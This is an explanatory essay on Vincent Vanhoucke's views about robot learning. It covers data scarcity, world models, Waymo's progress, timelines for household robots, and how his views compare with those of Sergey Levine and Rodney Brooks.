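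The rate soon changed. Generalist AI released GEN-0 in November 2025 after training it on more than 270,000 hours of manipulation data, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. That is about 31 years of data, which reduces Goldberg's ratio from 100,000 to roughly 3,200. It is also 60% of the hours in the Waymo study. Activant adds that the next model, GEN-1, averaged 99% success across several dexterous tasks in April 2026, compared with 64% for GEN-0. Most researchers have no comparable data. The largest open dataset of robot demonstrations holds 3,500 hours, or less than five months, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*.

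It's also unclear whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Goldberg thinks it needs more, because language is a single string drawn from some 20,000 common words, whereas a hand with fingers can move in about 20 independent ways. This argument is less decisive than it sounds. RT-2 described each arm movement with seven numbers, each with 256 possible values, which gives about as many combinations as there are strings of four words. Describing a 20-jointed hand the same way would give about as many combinations as there are strings of 11 words. Language models handle far longer strings, because most combinations never occur and the rest follow patterns. Goldberg himself calls this kind of compression "a glimmer of hope" for robots. His points about missing recordings and millimetre errors are stronger.

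Goldberg's remedy is to put robots to work before they are general-purpose. Conventional engineering makes a machine reliable enough at one job for customers to buy it, and the machine then collects data as it works. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. He also cites Waymo as an example. Vanhoucke also wanted robots to gather data this way, and he described Waymo's AI as working inside a separate layer of checks, so the two men differ less than the titles of Goldberg's articles suggest. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, still held in 2026 that deploying driverless cars safely at scale takes more than better AI (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*).

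Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* quotes Hans Peter Brøndmo, who ran Everyday Robots, as estimating that it will take "many, many thousands, maybe even millions of robots" working in the real world for end-to-end models to handle more than fairly narrow tasks. These models learn the whole path from camera image to movement. His estimate fits Goldberg's reasonably well: to collect 100,000 years of data in one year, a company would need 100,000 robots running day and night, or 300,000 working eight-hour days. But few customers will pay for that many robots until the robots are useful.

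### Could frontier models avoid the shortage?

*How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026; also published on Substack by ameliakmichael) questions whether robots need to collect all this data. Like Vanhoucke, it argues that common sense is no longer the main constraint. Physical Intelligence's π0 uses a vision-language model with only 3 billion parameters, and a larger one would not necessarily plan movements better, so new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) have had little direct effect on robots.

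According to the essay, this could change abruptly above some level of capability. A frontier model might control a robot itself, or direct smaller models that handle the movements. It might work out friction and contact well enough to build simulations that transfer to physical robots, or recover the missing hand movements from existing video. It might also invent better training methods. Any of these could bypass the slow accumulation of demonstrations, and scaling laws fitted to today's methods would then underestimate the speed of progress.

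Two of these routes face the obstacles Vanhoucke named: contact in simulation and causality in video. The essay contains no demonstration that a frontier model can overcome either, so the argument depends on how far one expects general reasoning to substitute for measurement. A model can reason about friction in general, but a robot may still have to touch a particular wet plate to learn how slippery it is.

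Direct control is easier to test. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of a robotic arm, simulated walking robots and a physical four-legged robot, at levels ranging from high-level instructions to commands for individual motors. *Robot-Use Agents* argues that the usual objections, that the models are slow and have poor spatial and physical understanding, are weakening with models such as Fable and Astra.

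Waymo (2026) still found vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive on their own. It uses them for deliberate reasoning and leaves immediate control to faster software. A humanoid poses a similar problem because its joints need adjusting hundreds or thousands of times a second. According to the essay, a division of labour is more likely at first, though robots may simply need more real-world data. The essay also notes that by August 2026 coding agents had become very useful in neighbouring fields without dramatically speeding up robotics.

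## How fast does he expect progress, and when might general-purpose robots arrive?

In February 2025 Vanhoucke expected progress in language models and robot models to accelerate further, but he did not say when a robot might run a household. His articles for Google, the transcript of his November 2025 podcast, and the summaries of his other interviews also give no dates for home robots. According to TubeGraph, he pointed out that many homes already have robots of a sort, such as dishwashers and washing machines, but said a mobile machine with arms, like Rosie in the cartoon *The Jetsons*, would take much longer to become common.

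Most of his forecasts come from that February interview, so the wording below follows the machine-made summary and not his own words.

| Date | Forecast | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Progress in language and robot models will accelerate | Only with a measure of progress, and the summary gives none |
| February 2025 | World models will be a key question for the next 12 to 24 months | Partly: the period ends in February 2027, but he posed a question and did not predict the answer |
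| February 2025 | Mobile robots will spread in logistics, industry, last-mile delivery, offices and hospitals before homes | Yes, for the order; there are no dates |
| February 2025 | Waymo's next big milestones will be new places, with Tokyo the first abroad | Yes, but there is no deadline |
| February 2025 | Humanoid robots could face a "humanoid winter" | No, because he described a risk without giving odds |
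| November 2025 | Driverless cars can become mainstream without another breakthrough | Only once they are mainstream |

The forecast about new places has been accurate so far. In February 2025 Waymo was providing more than 150,000 trips a week in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin, according to Unsupervised Learning. By November it was also carrying passengers in Atlanta and testing in Japan.

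### World models

Vanhoucke thought a reliable world model could transform driverless cars, because engineers could test a car in an accurate digital copy of the world. TubeGraph reports that he saw video generators such as OpenAI's Sora as early versions of such a model. They were hard to control, and their physics was least reliable in the rare situations that Waymo most needs to simulate. He wondered whether existing kinds of model could overcome these problems or researchers would need a new design.

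He was still cautious in November. On the Google DeepMind podcast he called controllable generation of sensor data "nascent", according to StationLM, and said "time will tell" whether it would solve the entire problem.

Three months later Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which its engineers built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. In one example, the simulation begins by following a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way. It then switches to camera and lidar images that the model generates as Waymo's software evades the vehicle. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.)

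The announcement came about 12 months after the February interview, at the start of the period he had named. He worked there, so he may well have known it was coming.

Vanhoucke told the podcast's host, Hannah Fry, that a driving simulator needs accurate geometry and physics more than beautiful lighting. Generated lidar helps with the geometry, because engineers can check its distances against the generated picture. It is harder to establish whether a simulated driver swerves as a real one would. Engineers could test this by giving the model the first few seconds of many recorded near-misses, letting it continue each one many times, and comparing how often the continuations end in a crash with how often the real encounters did.

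Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the wider field similarly. Some video models are beginning to learn how the physical world works, which could help AI move into physical spaces, but that move is still at an early stage.

### Why homes come last

Vanhoucke put homes last because mistakes there are more serious. In a warehouse, the operator can keep people out of the robot's way and budget for a few crushed boxes. A household robot has to work around children and pets without hurting them or damaging the house. Hospitals are among the easier settings because moving linen along a corridor is a much more limited job than looking after a patient, and staff can deal with a stuck robot.

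The order was a fairly safe forecast, because robots such as Ambi's package sorters were already working in logistics. Homes still seem difficult. In April, Ticong (2026) cited Stanford's AI Index in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reporting that robots failed about 88% of household tasks.

Yet some household skills have come sooner than specialists expected. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a roboticist who designed a test that robots beat within months. He had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter required a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, and he admitted he had "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers could do.

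For each task, the engineers trained a model on recordings of a person steering the robot through it hundreds of times. That probably explains how both results can be true. A robot can now learn a surprisingly delicate chore if its makers choose the chore in advance, but a household needs one that can handle whatever comes up. Spreading peanut butter is harder than most such chores, but Vanhoucke's complaint about robots that do a single task still applies.

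Even a very good success rate can be too low for a home. A household robot that did 50 tasks a day at the 99% success rate of Generalist AI's GEN-1 would fail about once every two days. If failures are independent, it would have only a 61% chance of getting through a day without one (0.99^50). Some failures, such as dropping a sock, would be harmless, but others, such as leaving a pan on a lit stove, could be dangerous.

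A language model might catch some of these failures. Anthropic tested language models as supervisors of a vision-language-action model (VLA), the same kind of model as RT-2. Newer supervisors were better at recognising that a proposed movement would fail. Overall, though, a supervised VLA still did slightly worse than the VLA alone, because supervisors sometimes interfered with movements that would have worked. The strongest supervisors did help on tasks that the VLA could not do alone.

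These results show that robots improved quickly after February 2025. GEN-1, for instance, came only five months after GEN-0 and failed far less often. But the results don't show whether progress is accelerating as he forecast. To measure whether the rate of improvement is rising, researchers would need results on the same tasks from at least three dates.

### The 1995 drive

Vanhoucke compared robotics with the history of driverless cars to explain how far it still had to go. According to TubeGraph, he said that general-purpose robots had not yet reached the equivalent of the first transcontinental autonomous drive, which took place in 1995.

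*Where Autonomous Vehicles Will Go Next* (Lindahl, 2026) describes that trip, "No Hands Across America". A vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University travelled 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego and steered itself for more than 98% of the way, so people steered for less than 57 miles.

Vanhoucke told Fry that the trip was about 98% autonomous, which is generous. Earlier in the conversation, he had called driving "the simplest robotics problem" because a car needs only two numbers, one for steering and one for speeding up or slowing down. The 1995 computer, called the Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler, controlled only the steering, while the researchers on board worked the pedals.

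Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, 25 years after the trip. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dmitri Dolgov*, an interview with Waymo's technology chief at the time, describes cars that are open to the public and have nobody in the driver's seat. Vanhoucke puts the gap at 30 years because he counted to 2025, when the service covered several cities.

A comparable milestone for robotics might be one robot doing varied chores in many unfamiliar homes, with a person taking over about 2% of the time. If robotics had reached that milestone in 2025 and the next stage also took 25 years, a public service would follow in 2050. Vanhoucke did not make this calculation, and there are good reasons not to take the date literally.

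Much of the 25 years passed before anyone had suitable technology. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, 14 years after the 1995 drive, and needed another 11 years to reach the public. Vanhoucke counted about five generations of technology along the way, from conventional robotics through machine learning and computer vision to transformers (the network design behind most language models) and foundation models. Robot makers in 2025 could start with all of them. Counting 11 years rather than 25 from 2025 would put the arrival of general-purpose robots in 2036.

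Robots also have an advantage over cars when something goes wrong. Vanhoucke told Fry that a car in trouble can usually stop on a city street, but that stopping on a freeway is dangerous. A wheeled robot tidying a living room can nearly always stop safely. Its early mistakes are therefore less serious, so a company can put it to work sooner, while it is still imperfect.

But general-purpose robots have a harder task than self-driving cars. Vanhoucke said that most robots have to predict hundreds of numbers, while a car has to predict two. Roads also resemble one another more than homes do. He found American cities fairly uniform to drive in, and every driver is supposed to follow the same written rules, but there are no such rules for where people keep their scissors.

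Some of these differences suggest that robots will take less time than cars did and others suggest more, and nobody knows how large the differences are, so we can't use the comparison to predict a date. It is still a reason to distrust anyone who treats a good demonstration as a sign that a product is close. Even with only two numbers to predict, cars took another 11 years after a well-funded company began working on the problem.

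### What makes the last stretch slow

Automated advertised its January 2026 interview with Vanhoucke as explaining why scaling is harder than innovation, but no transcript of his answers is available. He discussed much the same question two months earlier in his interview with Wing.

He told Wing that the challenge is often "AI and…", meaning AI plus everything a company needs to operate it safely at scale, rather than whether to use AI. The hard part is connecting it to systems that don't use AI. He said many companies present their products as assistants, partly because a product doesn't have to be perfect when a person is in the loop. To remove that person, a company has to show that the system will handle its own failures, and he considered this kind of validation very difficult.

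According to TubeGraph, Waymo's models adapted remarkably well as the company expanded to new cities, and much of the remaining effort went into evaluation, regulation and winning residents' trust. Some of the work is still technical. Vanhoucke told Fry that the car has to treat a small pile of snow differently from a rock of the same size, and that people in Japan seem to gesture at cars more often than Americans do. Waymo also simulates events it hopes its cars never encounter, such as a pile-up directly ahead, and trains the car on the results.

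By August 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). That is about 70,000 times the length of the 1995 route. Vanhoucke said in November 2025 that the cars' rate of crashes causing severe injury was about 88% below that of human drivers in similar surroundings. Both figures come from Waymo or its staff. He regarded better-than-human safety as a business requirement for driverless cars.

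Vanhoucke thought driverless cars no longer needed a new breakthrough. He was less sure that people would stop driving altogether. He could imagine grandchildren asking whether people really used to drive by hand, but he said whether people stopped driving would depend partly on cost and accessibility. He did not expect roads to be rebuilt for driverless cars soon.

Martial Hebert, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, has worked on autonomous vehicles since their early days. According to the description of Automated's *Martial Hebert on Why Self-Driving Cars Took So Long* (2026), the core technology has existed for years and people had the wrong expectations. Vanhoucke gives more weight to the technology because he thinks it took several generations of AI to reach the necessary performance. Robots can skip much of the delay that self-driving cars had if its main cause was inadequate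 AI, but they will face it too if the cause was the time it took to make a working system dependable.

### Humanoids, Levine and Brooks

Vanhoucke called humanoid robots both overhyped and underhyped. He thought they were overhyped because investors had put in a great deal of money without any guarantee of success. If investors lost patience, the field could enter a "humanoid winter", like the periods when AI funding collapsed after researchers failed to deliver on their promises. He thought humanoids were underhyped because robotics as a whole needed them to succeed. This is an odd use of the word, because if the whole field depends on humanoids, their failure would do more damage, but their success is no more likely.

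Sergey Levine, who helped start the Conference on Robot Learning with Vanhoucke, is much more definite about timing. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave 2030 as his median date for robots that can run a household on their own. He expects robots to become useful at limited jobs, learn from doing them, and then take on more. He also thinks they can avoid some of the delays that held back self-driving cars, because computer vision is far better than it was in 2009 and a robot can often correct a mistake and learn from it. Levine has a stake in being right, since he is one of seven co-founders of Physical Intelligence, as he told Automated.

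Rodney Brooks, who helped to shape robotics at MIT, expects much slower deployment. According to The Rundown Robotics's summary of his argument, human hands have about 17,000 touch receptors, and videos of people at work don't record what those receptors sense. Speech recognition and computer vision, the fields in which Vanhoucke made his name, could draw on decades of technology for recording sound and images, but there is nothing comparable for touch. Brooks therefore calls the idea of learning dexterity from video "pure fantasy thinking".

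Brooks's other objection concerns safety. A robot twice as large in every dimension has about eight times the mass, so at the same speed it hits a person with about eight times the energy. A walking humanoid also can't protect people by cutting its power, because it would fall over. Brooks predicts that within 15 years the most successful "humanoids" will not look human.

The key and peanut-butter tests count against a strong version of his point about touch, since cameras were enough for two jobs that seemed to need touch. But they don't show that cameras are enough for reliable work. Vanhoucke made a similar distinction about cars. He told Fry that cameras alone could probably match a human driver, but that Waymo also uses lidar and radar to do better. Robots may likewise learn many chores by sight and still need touch to do them reliably.

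Vanhoucke's views fall between Levine's and Brooks's. Like Levine, he thinks that language models have given robots much of the common sense they lacked and that software should come before the perfect body. He shares Brooks's concerns about physical contact and safety around people.

He and Levine may disagree more about when people can leave robots unsupervised than about what robots will be able to do. A robot that folds laundry while its owner is in the next room can, like a coding assistant, be worth having at 90% reliability, and the owner's corrections could supply the experience that Levine is counting on. When the owner goes out, the robot has to deal with its own failures, as a driverless car does. Levine's 2030 date is for robots that run the house by themselves, and Vanhoucke's reasons for putting homes last suggest that he would expect those robots to take longer.
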